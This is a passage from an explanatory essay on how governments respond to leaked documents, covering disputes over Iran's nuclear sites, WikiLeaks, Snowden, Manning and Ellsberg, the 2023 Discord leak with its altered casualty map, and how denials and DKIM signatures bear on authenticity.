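The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, is a more independent source. Its head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that the agency had seen no repair work at the damaged facilities since June 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). This does not directly test the DIA's estimate, because Iran may have been able to rebuild and chosen not to, particularly with further attacks likely. But the leaked claim that the centrifuges were largely intact now looks doubtful, because Reuters' *IAEA increasingly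 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed as destroyed or badly damaged.

The IAEA says that Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, but it has not been able to verify what has happened to this stockpile since the strikes. It is also increasingly concerned about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared in 2025 but has never let the agency inspect. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran was still keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites as of November 2026. The White House was probably right that the leaked assessment understated the damage to the plants, but nobody outside Iran can yet confirm that the programme as a whole was obliterated.

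### Did WikiLeaks have blood on its hands?

Officials can also accept that leaked documents are genuine and argue that disclosing them did more harm than anything they revealed. In his Baltimore speech, Alexander said that Snowden's leaks had caused "significant and irreversible damage", arguing that the NSA loses track of its targets whenever a capability becomes public. He gave no examples. The leaks to WikiLeaks three years earlier are a better test of such claims, since officials have had much longer to look for the harm.

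WikiLeaks, a website founded by Julian Assange, published about 75,000 American military reports from Afghanistan in July 2010. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had supplied them. WikiLeaks held back about 15,000 others, but the published files still named Afghans who had helped coalition forces. Days later Admiral Mike Mullen, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Assange and his source "might already have on their hands the blood of some young soldier" or an Afghan family. A Taliban spokesman said the group would study the files to find informers.

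Mullen had said only that the leak "might" already have led to deaths, and the first official findings were mixed. In August 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates wrote to the Senate Armed Services Committee that a review had not found any sensitive intelligence sources or methods compromised. But he thought naming Afghans was likely to cause significant harm. That November, as WikiLeaks began publishing American diplomatic cables, Gates called the consequences for foreign policy "fairly modest".

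The strongest evidence about deaths came on July 31, 2013, when Robert Carr, a retired brigadier general who had led the Pentagon's review of the leaks, testified for the prosecution at Manning's sentencing. He said the Taliban had claimed to have killed a man because of the leaks. Under questioning he acknowledged that the man's name was not in the published files, and the judge disregarded that part of his testimony. Carr could not point to anyone named in the files whom the Taliban had killed as a result.

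In 2020 lawyers for the United States told a London court considering Assange's extradition that some people identified in the documents had since disappeared, but conceded that they could not prove WikiLeaks was the cause. When Assange pleaded guilty to an Espionage Act charge in 2024, the judge noted that the government had identified no personal victim.

Other harms are well documented. The State Department warned hundreds of people named in the cables and moved a few to safer places. The Ethiopian journalist Argaw Ashine fled his country in 2011 after a cable named him and officials questioned him about a source. The American ambassador to Mexico resigned after his criticisms of the Mexican security forces became public, and Ecuador expelled the American ambassador over a cable about police corruption.

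The Pentagon had a large team looking for damage and prosecutors had good reason to present it, so their failure to document a single death over 14 years counts against the claim that WikiLeaks caused deaths. Some people may still have died because of the leak, since the Taliban killed many suspected informers and investigators could rarely establish how it had chosen them. Warnings may also have saved people whom the leak had endangered. The lack of a documented death does not excuse the publication of informants' names, which put people at risk whether or not the Taliban found them.

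### Corrections that reporters needed

Sometimes officials dispute the meaning of a leaked document because journalists have misread it. In 2013 the press reported 2,776 incidents from a leaked NSA audit as privacy violations. Alexander told the Senate Judiciary Committee that about three-quarters of them were "roamers", foreign targets who had travelled to the United States. The NSA had noticed this and stopped collecting their communications, as its rules required.

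By Alexander's figures, the correction removes about 2,080 of the 2,776 incidents, leaving roughly 700. At the same hearing, Leahy pointed out that the secret surveillance court had separately criticised the government for "systemic noncompliance".

The *New York Times* had also reported that the NSA was using metadata to map Americans' social connections. Alexander called it "flat-out wrong" to say that the agency was creating dossiers on Americans. His denial was only partly convincing, because he confirmed much of the story's factual basis. He acknowledged that since 2009 the NSA had been allowed to follow chains of contacts through American phone numbers and email addresses, and said it did so to understand networks abroad.

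### Why independent access matters

The phone-records order showed what the NSA collected, but not whether the records had stopped any attacks. Only the government had the case files. It gave Congress a classified list of all 54 cases and publicly identified just four. Officials could choose which successes to describe, and outsiders could not check whether those were typical.

Reporters could still compare the officials' statements with each other. ProPublica did this in October 2013 and found no evidence that the figure of 54 thwarted attacks was accurate. That December a federal judge, Richard Leon, cited its article when he ruled that the phone-records programme was probably unconstitutional. But ProPublica could not determine what the phone records had contributed to the cases that were still secret.

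Leahy could read the secret list and say that it did not convince him, but he could not publish it to explain why. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could see the secret evidence, ask the intelligence agencies follow-up questions, and report on the evidence. By law, no more than three of its five members could belong to the same party.

In *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014), the board's chairman described its safeguards against error. The agencies checked the draft passages on the programme's effectiveness for factual mistakes but did not review the board's conclusions, and the classification review changed none of the board's analysis. This process made it hard for officials to dismiss the findings as the work of people who had not seen the evidence.

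A court can do something similar by making officials answer questions under oath, as Carr had to at Manning's sentencing. In Iran, the inspectors who could settle the dispute cannot get in. The White House benefits from the resulting uncertainty, though it does not control the inspectors' access.

Independent checking also tends to come late. In July 2013, six months before the board published its findings, the House narrowly rejected a proposal to end the collection of phone records. In a statement on the proposal, Representative Joe Heck defended the programme by saying it had thwarted 54 plots against the United States. The board had only recently become able to check such claims. It had no members from early 2008 until August 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office a week before the *Guardian* published the phone-records order.

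## Calling the leaker a traitor or a foreign agent

Officials who can't easily dispute a leaked document can still talk about the person who released it. The phone-records order that Edward Snowden leaked was a few pages of legal language, and understanding it required learning about Section 215 and a secret court. Snowden was a 29-year-old who had flown to Hong Kong without telling his girlfriend where he was going, and reporters would have been curious about him whatever officials said. The descriptions in The New York Review of Books' *Whistleblower, Leaker, Traitor, Spy* include "hacker, high-school dropout, narcissist". Such attacks concern a leaker's motives, loyalty, mental state or foreign ties. Some may be true, and a few can affect how people should read the documents.

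### Insult, criminal charge and factual claim

The word "traitor" can be an insult, a criminal accusation or a claim that someone works for another country, and speakers often switch between these meanings. In June 2013 Senator Dianne Feinstein said that she did not look at Snowden's leak "as being a whistleblower" and called it an act of treason. Prosecutors charged Snowden that month with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act, but not with treason.

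| Accusation | What the accuser has to prove |
|---|---|
| "Traitor" as an insult | Nothing, because it expresses a moral judgment |
| Treason | The accused owed the United States allegiance and made war on it, or intentionally helped its enemies. The Constitution requires two witnesses to the same act or a confession in open court |
| Unauthorised disclosure under the Espionage Act | The accused wilfully gave national defence information to someone not entitled to it, who can be a journalist |
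| Aiding the enemy, under military law | The accused knowingly gave the enemy intelligence, directly or indirectly |
| Working for a foreign service | Recruitment, instructions, payment or an agreed handover |

The Espionage Act's name causes much of the confusion between leakers and foreign agents, since a leaker can violate the act without any contact with a spy. Treason is a much narrower crime, because American law generally reserves "enemies" for those in open hostilities with the United States. Even Julius Rosenberg, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, was convicted of conspiracy to commit espionage, not treason. Other countries define treason differently, and Israel convicted Mordechai Vanunu of it for talking to a newspaper.

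A claim that the leaker works for a foreign service differs from the other claims because it could explain which documents came out and why. It also depends on timing, since a meeting with foreign agents after a leak does not show that they arranged the leak.

### Daniel Ellsberg and the Soviet embassy

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of American decisions on Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst who had worked on the history, had copied it and given it to the paper. President Richard Nixon's aides heard from the FBI that the Soviet embassy in Washington had also received a set, and some of them suspected that Ellsberg was working with Soviet intelligence. Nobody has produced evidence that he sent the embassy anything. Ellsberg's indictment covered theft, conspiracy and Espionage Act offences, and did not accuse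 him of dealing with the Soviet Union.

The White House was also interested in Ellsberg's mental state. In July Howard Hunt, a former CIA officer on its staff, proposed collecting derogatory information to work out "how to destroy his public image and credibility". The first version of the CIA's psychological profile was little help, since it suggested that Ellsberg believed he was acting out of a higher patriotism. On September 3 burglars sent by Hunt and his colleague G. Gordon Liddy broke into the Beverly Hills office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist but found nothing the White House could use.

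The judge at Ellsberg's trial learned of the burglary in April 1973, and on May 11 he dismissed every charge because of it and other government misconduct. A jury later convicted John Ehrlichman, the Nixon aide who had approved a covert operation to examine the files of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

Ellsberg's reputation has since reversed. *Leaking and Legitimacy*, by the legal scholar Kwoka, describes his leak as the most famous in American history and "now widely acclaimed". In 2013 commentators called him a patriot to contrast him with Snowden, although Ellsberg said the two of them were alike. The Pentagon Papers stayed the same while his reputation changed, and their authenticity had not depended on his character, since the government had gone to court in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing them.

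### Chelsea Manning and the charge of aiding the enemy

Army prosecutors charged Chelsea Manning, who gave WikiLeaks the Afghan war reports and diplomatic cables, with aiding the enemy, which carried a maximum penalty of life in prison. They argued that her training had taught her that enemies read the internet, so she knew that anything WikiLeaks published would reach them. They did not claim that she had been in touch with al-Qaeda, but they showed that Osama bin Laden had asked for some of the material and that American forces had found it among his files.

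On July 30, 2013, a military judge acquitted Manning of aiding the enemy but convicted her of most of the other charges, including several under the Espionage Act. The bin Laden evidence was good proof that al-Qaeda had obtained the files, but the charge depended on what Manning knew when she sent them. A conviction on the prosecutors' theory would have put many ordinary press sources at risk, because an enemy can read almost anything a newspaper puts online.

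Manning's 35-year sentence shows how severely the law can treat a leaker who is not a foreign agent. President Obama later commuted it to nearly seven years, according to Boot's article on why the government prosecutes leakers but not the journalists who publish their material. Although Manning had been acquitted of aiding the enemy, President Trump called Manning an "ungrateful traitor" in January 2017.

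### Edward Snowden and the House committee

Suspicion about Snowden fell first on China, because he had gone to Hong Kong, and then on Russia, where he landed on June 23, 2013. Former vice president Dick Cheney called him a traitor and said he was suspicious about a Chinese connection. In January 2014 Representative Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Intelligence Committee, suggested on television that Snowden had not ended up in Moscow by coincidence. But Admiral Michael Rogers, who took over the NSA that spring, said Snowden was probably not working for a foreign intelligence service.

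The House Intelligence Committee investigated Snowden for two years and voted unanimously to adopt the findings. Its announcement, *Intelligence Committee Approves Snowden Report* (2016), describes him as a "disgruntled employee" rather than a principled whistleblower. In a letter to President Obama opposing a pardon, the members wrote, "He is not a whistleblower. He is a criminal" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Snowden Aftermath*). The committee published a three-page summary in September 2016 and a heavily redacted version of the full report that December.

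The evidence that Snowden was "disgruntled" came mostly from office disputes. In June 2012 he installed a software patch that crashed servers at several NSA sites. When a manager sent round a sarcastic email asking who had done it, Snowden replied to everyone, accused the manager of finger-pointing and copied in a much more senior official. He got a sharp reprimand and apologised, and the manager accepted the apology. According to the committee's press release, he began illegally downloading documents two weeks after the reprimand. In the full report, the gap was nearly three weeks, from June 22 to July 12. A grievance may have contributed to his decision, but the timing alone is weak evidence that it was the main reason.

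The House Intelligence Committee had a stronger case when it checked Snowden's own account. He had called Clapper's testimony his breaking point, but he had started mass downloading eight months before it. He told the European Parliament that he had reported his concerns to more than ten officials, but the committee found no evidence of this. It did find that he had gone to an NSA compliance office because he was upset about failing a training course on Section 702, and that he had later emailed the agency's lawyers to ask whether executive orders rank equally with statutes. He did not question the legality of the surveillance on either occasion. He had also used colleagues' login credentials to reach files, and one of those colleagues lost a security clearance and resigned.

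Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received NSA archives from Snowden, replied to the committee's summary in *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*, published by The Century Foundation. He reviewed the six examples the committee gave for calling Snowden a "serial exaggerator and fabricator" and called four of them egregiously false. The committee said that Snowden had never obtained a high school equivalency diploma, but Gellman had seen a Maryland test report that recorded his score and the diploma's number. The committee also said that Snowden had left army training with shin splints rather than broken legs, but his army papers recorded stress fractures in both shins.

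Gellman conceded one example, that Snowden had told his employer he needed time off for epilepsy treatment when he was really leaving for Hong Kong. Another, the committee's claim that Snowden had stolen the answers to an NSA employment test, remains unresolved. The committee's full report cited a magazine interview with the agency's deputy director. Gellman thought a systems engineer of Snowden's experience would not have needed the answers, which is a reasonable inference but not proof. He had an obvious interest in defending his source and said so, but his best points rest on official records that anyone with access can check.

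The committee stated that since Snowden reached Moscow he "has had, and continues to have, contact with Russian intelligence services". The section containing this claim is almost entirely blacked out. According to RFE/RL, the committee redacted its source as classified but also cited a National Public Radio interview. Sentinel Colorado's *Inquiry says Snowden in contact with Russia's spy services* reports that the committee relied on a senior Russian official's assertion that Snowden "did share intelligence", which a Russian official has reasons to say whether or not it is true.

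Even if the committee was right that Snowden had contact with foreign intelligence, that would not show that Russia or China had directed the leak. Snowden first approached a journalist in December 2012, six months before he landed in Moscow, and the public part of the committee's claim covers only what happened after he arrived. Gellman wrote that Snowden was on his way to Ecuador and had not planned to settle in Russia, but the US government trapped him in the Moscow airport by revoking his passport. Snowden said that a Russian intelligence officer approached him at the airport and that he refused to help. The committee also disclosed that the intelligence agencies' damage assessment, unlike earlier ones, had not examined whether the leaker was a foreign agent.

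Snowden answered on Twitter that the committee had "no evidence of harmful intent, foreign influence, or harm", according to Business Insider's *Edward Snowden 'has had and continues to have contact' with Russian intel* (2016). The public had indeed seen no proof of foreign influence, though the redacted pages may contain more. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and became a citizen in 2022, which makes the suspicion easier to believe but adds no evidence about what happened in 2013. Some commentators now treat it as settled. Outside the Beltway's *Whistleblowers vs Leakers vs Spies* states flatly that Snowden "was a Russian agent".

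Snowden's honesty matters most for claims that rested on his word alone, such as that he could wiretap anyone from his desk.

### WikiLeaks as a "hostile intelligence service"

In March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents on the CIA's hacking tools. The agency's new director, Mike Pompeo, responded the following month in his first public speech in the job, *Director Pompeo Delivers Remarks at CSIS* (Pompeo, 2017). He called WikiLeaks "a non-state hostile intelligence service often abetted by state actors like Russia" and Julian Assange a narcissist, a fraud and a coward.

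Pompeo justified the label by saying that WikiLeaks had encouraged its followers to get jobs at the CIA, directed Manning's theft of particular secrets, and concentrated on the United States while seeking support from undemocratic countries. He also cited American intelligence agencies' conclusion that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had used WikiLeaks to release files it had hacked from the Democratic National Committee in 2016.

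The GRU's role is the best supported of these claims. In 2018 Robert Mueller, a special counsel, charged GRU officers with the hacking and described how they had passed the files to WikiLeaks. But a foreign service can use a publisher without controlling it, and Mueller did not charge Assange. Pompeo's claim about Manning is harder to judge. She told the court that WikiLeaks had not pressured her, while prosecutors later alleged that Assange had encouraged her and offered to help crack a password. In 2024 Assange pleaded guilty to conspiring with her to obtain and disclose defence secrets. No American court has found that he worked for Russia.

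Politicians' opinions of WikiLeaks also depended on whose secrets it was publishing. Sullivan and Riechmann (2017), in *CIA director calls WikiLeaks a 'hostile intelligence service'*, noted that Pompeo's condemnation differed sharply from President Trump's earlier praise. As a candidate in 2016, when WikiLeaks was publishing Democrats' emails, Trump had said he loved WikiLeaks.

Pompeo combined the attack with non-confirmation, saying that the CIA does not comment on whether documents posted online are authentic and that he would not either. But in the same speech he complained of "misappropriated secrets" and the harm from recent disclosures, which came close to admitting that the documents were real.

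The hacking documents came from Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer whom a jury convicted in 2022. Prosecutors said he acted out of anger at how the agency had treated him in a workplace dispute. The government thus attributed the leak to a "disgruntled employee" while confirming, through the prosecution, that the documents were genuine.

### When it matters who sent the documents

Foreign intelligence services do recruit American insiders. Aldrich Ames of the CIA sold the Soviet Union the names of its agents, and Ana Montes of the Defense Intelligence Agency spied for Cuba. Spies like these want their theft to stay secret, so a leaker who goes to the newspapers is not acting like a typical spy. But an intelligence service can decide that publishing stolen files will do more damage than keeping them, as Russia's GRU did in 2016.

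An intelligence service that wants files published usually hides behind an intermediary. An American intelligence report on the 2020 election named Andriy Derkach, a Ukrainian legislator tied to Russian intelligence, as one. According to The Daily Beast, he passed allegations about Joe Biden's family to Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani. Other countries have interfered in this way too. *The Simulation of Scandal* (2020) examines four operations in American politics between 2016 and 2019 in which hackers stole and leaked private material. Public accounts attributed them to the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia, all American partners.

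Genuine documents from such a source can still mislead. Suppose a foreign intelligence service steals the emails of two rival parties and publishes only one set. Every email may be real, but voters will get a false comparison. The service can also mix altered pages with the real ones. Citizen Lab's *Tainted Leaks* describes a case of this in which the victim was a journalist critical of the Russian government. A reader who knows where the files came from can look for missing context and insist on better authentication.

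Leakers acting alone can mislead in similar ways, particularly when they take far more than they have read. Kwoka calls this a "deluge leak" and distinguishes it from a whistleblower's disclosure of a particular policy. Critics of Snowden and Manning emphasize this difference. A ClearanceJobs commentary, for example, notes that many of Snowden's documents had nothing to do with the surveillance he said he was exposing. The House committee said he took 1.5 million documents, of which the press had published or cited less than a tenth of one percent. Gellman replied that intelligence chiefs had only guessed at the total. Still, it is fair to ask why Snowden took so many files on other subjects if he wanted to expose domestic surveillance.

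These are good reasons to publish a leak's origin alongside its contents, but they are less persuasive coming from a government that holds the rest of the files. If officials think the leaker chose misleading documents, they can release the ones that correct the picture, or show them to an independent body if they are too sensitive to publish. Accusing the leaker of disloyalty supplies none of the missing context, and it can draw attention away from what was leaked. *The Simulation of Scandal* argues that when people discover a hack, the scandal becomes about the hack instead of the hacked information, which benefits anyone the information embarrasses.

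### What the polls asked

About a month after the first Snowden stories, Quinnipiac University asked 2,014 registered voters whether they regarded him as "more of a traitor, or more of a whistle-blower". According to *U.S. Voters Say Snowden Is Whistle-Blower, Not Traitor* (2013), 55% chose whistle-blower, 34% chose traitor and 11% were unsure. Voters under 30 chose whistle-blower by 68% to 23%. Republicans and Democrats both leaned toward whistle-blower, even though political leaders had almost unanimously condemned him. When Quinnipiac repeated the question at the end of July, the result was again 55% to 34%.

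A Pew Research Center survey from October 30 to November 6 found almost the reverse, with 55% saying that the leaks had harmed the public interest and 34% that they had served it. Some of the difference must come from the wording, since a sincere whistleblower can still do harm. But opinion may also have shifted. In June, people under 30 had told Pew by 60% to 34% that the leak served rather than harmed the public interest, and older people were almost evenly divided. Between the two Pew surveys, Snowden accepted asylum in Russia and newspapers published many more of his documents, so we can't tell from the polls how much the talk of foreign ties contributed to any shift.

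People's opinions of the leaker also did not always match their views on prosecuting him or on the programme he had exposed. In the June survey, 54% wanted the government to prosecute whoever was responsible, including 59% of both Republicans and Democrats. In Quinnipiac's first poll, voters supported the phone-records programme by 51% to 45%, so at least 6% must have both called Snowden a whistle-blower and supported the programme.

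Americans use "treason" far more loosely than the Constitution defines it. In a May 2017 poll of 1,000 likely voters, 53% considered "the leaking of classified information to the media an act of treason", according to Rasmussen Reports' *53% Say Media Leaks Are Act of Treason* (2017). Leaks were troubling a Republican president at the time, and 73% of Republicans held this view, compared with 36% of Democrats. An earlier Pew survey, taken around the trial of Lewis "Scooter" Libby, an aide to Vice President Cheney, found a similar partisan split. Among people who knew what a news leak was, 53% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans said leaks serve the public interest.

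Support is much higher when the question describes a whistleblower reporting fraud. Whistleblower Network News' *Marist Survey Results* (2020) reports that 86% of Americans in a 2020 poll said such people deserve protection. The outlet commissioned the poll and campaigns for whistleblowers, so the figure calls for some caution. The two polls asked about different acts, but the gap suggests why officials and leakers argue over what to call a leaker.

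None of these surveys measured whether people believed the leak. Quinnipiac's question presented the leak as genuine, describing Snowden as someone who had released information about the phone programme.

### Does discrediting the leaker discredit the leak?

No experiment published as of late 2026 appears to have given people the same leaked document, varied only what they heard about the leaker's loyalty or foreign ties, and measured how far they believed its contents. Some of the closest work, a set of experiments in a nationally representative American survey, found that support for public employees who expose wrongdoing was affected by how serious the wrongdoing was, the drawbacks of reporting it, and what reporting it would achieve. The experiments did not test attacks on the employee's character.

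The best evidence on personal attacks comes from research on scientific claims. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) gave 439 college students short claims by named scientists, such as that a chemical in foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The topics were invented or obscure, so few students would have held firm opinions about them. Some claims appeared alone, and others came with a criticism of the study or the scientist. The students rated each claim on a six-point scale.

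| Criticism | Average drop in support for the claim (points) |
|---|---|
| The scientist faked data in an earlier study | 0.79 |
| The scientist faked data in this study | 0.70 |
| The study had a design flaw | 0.63 |
| The scientist took money from a company that benefited | 0.59 |
| Colleagues thought the scientist was sloppy | 0.15 |
| The scientist's degree came from a weak university | 0.07 |

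The first four results did not reliably differ from each other, and the last two did not reliably differ from zero. A second experiment with 199 adults produced nearly the same pattern. So attacks on a scientist's honesty or financial interests did as much damage as pointing out a real flaw in the study, while attacks on competence did very little. If leaks work the same way, saying that Snowden is in Russian pay would hurt his claims, but calling him a high-school dropout would not.

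That assumption is doubtful. The students had only the scientist's word to go on, so it was sensible to care whether the scientist was honest. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that an agency broke the law, and an insider then says that it did. Assume that an honest insider would say so only if it was true, and a malicious one would say so either way. If the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the insider is malicious, she should be about 91% sure that the agency broke the law. If officials persuade her that the chance of malice is 60%, she should be only about 63% sure. This calculation doesn't apply to the text of a document that the government admits is genuine.

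An insider's willingness to suffer for a claim can also be evidence of sincerity. Joseph (2018) argues in *National Security Whistleblowing*, a plan for a survey experiment, that outsiders can rarely verify allegations about national security, so harsh punishment may encourage honest whistleblowing. Someone who risks decades in prison is less likely to be inventing a story. Calling that person a paid agent or an attention-seeker gives another explanation for the risk they took.

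Leaked documents seem to carry some credibility of their own. In an online experiment described in *Hacking the discourse*, people generally found leaked emails more believable than other political information from anonymous sources. This credibility may make forged emails more dangerous.

Warnings about foreign involvement can weaken a leak's effect. Levin (2023) found strong evidence that when American intelligence agencies exposed Russian operations before the 2020 election, the exposure reduced the operations' effects on the public. But the agencies were identifying a foreign operation, not attacking an insider's loyalty, and people can discount material from Russia without deciding that every document in it is false. Some people also distrust such warnings. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace*, a study of how Americans judge official claims about who carried out a cyberattack, found that opinion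 was polarised, particularly about the threat from Russia.

Attacks on a whistleblower inside an organisation can make it harder to judge whether the warning is true. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of whistleblowing in Britain's National Health Service, but does not test it with data. In the model, colleagues file complaints against the whistleblower. If managers welcome the first complaint, others have more reason to add their own. Whoever judges the original warning then cannot fully separate honest evidence from material written to discredit the whistleblower. Even someone who suspects a campaign may reject a true warning, because consistent complaints are hard to recognise as false.

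## Claiming that leaked documents are fake or altered

Calling a leaked document fake goes further than attacking the leaker, because readers who believe the claim have no reason to consider the contents. Officials use "fake" to make at least four different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

| The claim | Evidence that would support it | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
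| Someone forged the whole document | Mistakes that the supposed author would not make | The events it describes |
| Someone altered a genuine document | An earlier copy with different contents | Everything outside the altered part |
| Someone mixed genuine files with fakes | At least one identified fake | Any other file in the batch |
| A hostile intelligence service supplied genuine files | Evidence of the route they took | Every word in them |

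Some documents are complete forgeries. In March 2003 the IAEA told the UN Security Council that documents describing a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq were not authentic. One letter, dated 2000, bore the name of a foreign minister who had left office about a decade earlier. The claim about a hostile service does not allege forgery, though people often assume it does.

### The Discord leak of 2023

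Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old who maintained classified computers for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared secrets with about 30 people on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. He first typed out what he had read and later posted photographs of the documents. According to Snopes (2023), a member of the group copied more than 30 of them to another Discord server on March 1 and 2, 2023, and ten reached a server for Minecraft players on March 4. Few people noticed until April 5, when some of the documents appeared on the message board 4chan and the messaging app Telegram. The Pentagon announced an investigation the next day.

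One leaked document was a map of the war in Ukraine with American estimates of the dead on each side. The version posted on a pro-Russian Telegram channel had different numbers.

| Soldiers killed | Original map | Version on Telegram |
|---|---|---|
| Russian | 35,500–43,500 | 16,000–17,500 |
| Ukrainian | 16,000–17,500 | 61,000–71,500 |

Whoever edited the map listed Ukraine's death figures as Russia's, then swapped the first two digits of each Ukrainian figure, so that 16 became 61 and 17.5 became 71.5. Ukrainska Pravda (2023) reported that Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public sources, found the original figures in the copy posted on March 4, a month before the Telegram version. Another leaked document also had the original figures, according to Check Your Fact's *Did The Leaked Pentagon Documents Show Ukraine Suffered 71,000 Dead?* (2023). The Associated Press had reported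 the altered numbers without mentioning the originals, and the website The Grayzone ran a story based on 71,500 Ukrainian deaths.

Readers had little to compare these numbers with, because Ukraine rarely published its own losses. This was still a problem two years later, when DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors seed narratives to undermine Western military aid to Ukraine* (2025) pointed out that the shortage of official figures and the wide range of outside estimates gave pro-Russian campaigns an opportunity.

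Ukrainian officials dismissed much more than the altered numbers. Mykhailo Podolyak, a presidential adviser, called the files "photoshop" and "virtual fake leaks", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023). Andriy Yusov, a military intelligence spokesman, said that Russia's most successful recent operations had taken place in Photoshop. Some of the casualty figures were indeed false. But President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's office also announced that he and his commanders had discussed how to stop leaks of military plans, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Cyprus Mail (2023) carried a Reuters story in which three American officials said that Russia or its supporters were probably behind the leak. The officials were wrong about who had leaked the files, although someone had tampered with the casualty figures, as they believed.

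South Korea had more to lose if the files were genuine. They described its officials' worry that ammunition sold to the United States would end up in Ukraine, which could break South Korea's policy of not arming countries at war. According to The Korea Times (2023), the documents cited a signals intelligence report and included the national security adviser's suggestion to sell 330,000 artillery shells to Poland instead. The reference to signals intelligence implied that the Americans had been listening to an ally's private discussions two months before its president was due in Washington on a state visit.

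On April 11 the South Korean president's office said that the two countries' defence chiefs had agreed that "a considerable amount of the documents were fabricated". It did not say whether this included the parts about South Korea. Bae, Seo and colleagues reported in *South Korea claims ‘considerable amount’ of information in leaked Pentagon documents* that the Pentagon confirmed the two men had spoken but would not give details. Kim Tae-hyo, the deputy national security adviser, went further and called the information about the internal discussions "untrue" and "altered", according to The Irish Times (2023). Nobody in Seoul published an unaltered version or identified a changed passage.

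The United Arab Emirates disputed the substance of a leaked document, calling any suggestion that it had deepened ties with Russian intelligence "categorically false". Reporters could not authenticate the document, but it resembled others in the leak (Fortune, 2023). The denial could be true even if the document was genuine, because intelligence analysts can be wrong.

### Charging the leaker

At first, American officials would not confirm that the leaked documents were authentic. On April 9 the Pentagon said it was still assessing the "validity" of photographs that "appear to contain sensitive and highly classified material", according to VOA News' *US Assessing Apparent Leak of Classified Documents* (2023). The next day John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said that someone had doctored some of the documents, but he would not vouch for the rest. Other officials were already telling reporters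 that many were authentic.

The FBI arrested Teixeira on April 13, and prosecutors charged him the next day with keeping and sharing national defence information. President Biden said the same day that the government was still determining whether the documents were valid, according to Fortune (2023). An FBI agent was much more definite in the sworn statement supporting the charges, calling one of the documents "the Government Document". The agent wrote that a government agency's logs showed Teixeira opening it about a day before another user reposted its contents, according to a passage quoted in emptywheel's *The Investigation into Jack Teixeira*. After the arrest, a Pentagon spokeswoman referred simply to "the unauthorized disclosure of classified documents", according to the U.S. Department of Defense transcript *Deputy Pentagon Press Secretary Sabrina Singh Holds a Press Briefing*.

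The charges against Teixeira conflicted with any claim that the files were all fake. To convict him, prosecutors had to connect him to real defence information, and an outsider's forgery would not qualify. He pleaded guilty to six counts in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years that November. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison* states that he posted images of hundreds of classified documents. Israel had faced the same problem in 1986, when its charges against Mordechai Vanunu discredited a newspaper's attempt to present him as a hoaxer.

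Officials can avoid this conflict by specifying what was altered. Prosecutors could charge Teixeira over the genuine map while Kirby truthfully said that someone had doctored a copy. Teixeira's conviction did not prove that every image circulating online was authentic or that American analysts were right about South Korea. But it made Seoul's broad claim much less believable, since its closest ally was sending a man to prison for leaking the files.

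A government that wants to keep calling a document fake therefore has a reason not to prosecute the person who leaked it. Forgoing prosecution is a serious drawback if officials also want to deter other leakers.

### What a denial tells the reader

Bayes' theorem applies to a claim of forgery as it does to the denial of a story. Suppose a reader thinks a leaked document is 80% likely to be genuine, and that the government calls 90% of fakes and 60% of genuine documents forgeries.

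Out of 100 such documents, 80 are genuine and the government denies 48 of them. The other 20 are fake and it denies 18. Of the 66 documents it denies, 48 are genuine, so a denied document has about a 73% chance of being genuine. The denial lowers her estimate by only seven points. To bring it down to 50%, the government would need a reputation for denying fakes at four times the rate it denies genuine documents. If it denies both at the same rate, her estimate stays at 80%.

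A government's silence is also evidence of whether a document is genuine. In the example, the government does not deny 32 genuine documents and only two fakes, so a reader who sees no denial should be about 94% sure that the document is genuine. If a government usually denounces fakes, its silence about a real leak suggests that the leak is genuine, which gives it a reason to deny everything.

A vague denial of a whole batch of documents is harder to assess. CNN reviewed 53 of the Discord documents, and journalists showed that someone had altered one map. If that were the only alteration among the 53, about 2% of the documents would be altered. Officials could still truthfully say that the leak contains doctored material and let people doubt whichever document is most embarrassing.

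### How people authenticate a document

Emails offer the strongest technical check. Most large email providers sign outgoing messages with a system called DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, which providers adopted to fight spam and forged sender addresses. It works like this:

1. The provider's server turns the body of the message and some of its headers, such as the sender and date, into short codes called hashes. Changing a single letter changes the result.
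2. The server signs the result with a private key that only the provider should have, and attaches the signature to the message.
3. The provider publishes a matching public key.
4. Anyone with the complete original message can repeat the calculation and use the public key to check the signature.

A valid signature is very strong evidence that the email provider's server sent that exact message. It does not show who typed it, whether the contents are true, or whether the leaker left out other emails. Checking the signature requires the original message file, not a printout or screenshot, and the key in use when the message was sent. Weak keys also make forgery possible. In 2012 a mathematician cracked one that Google was using and sent its founders emails that appeared to come from each other.

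Most leaked government documents carry no such signature. The Discord files were photographs of printed pages, so people had to authenticate them in other ways. Comparing copies exposed the altered map. *The New York Times* matched details at the edges of some photographs to the inside of Teixeira's childhood home. A file's metadata, such as its author, dates and software, can reveal a careless forgery, but anyone can edit metadata, so finding nothing wrong with it is only weak evidence that the file is genuine.

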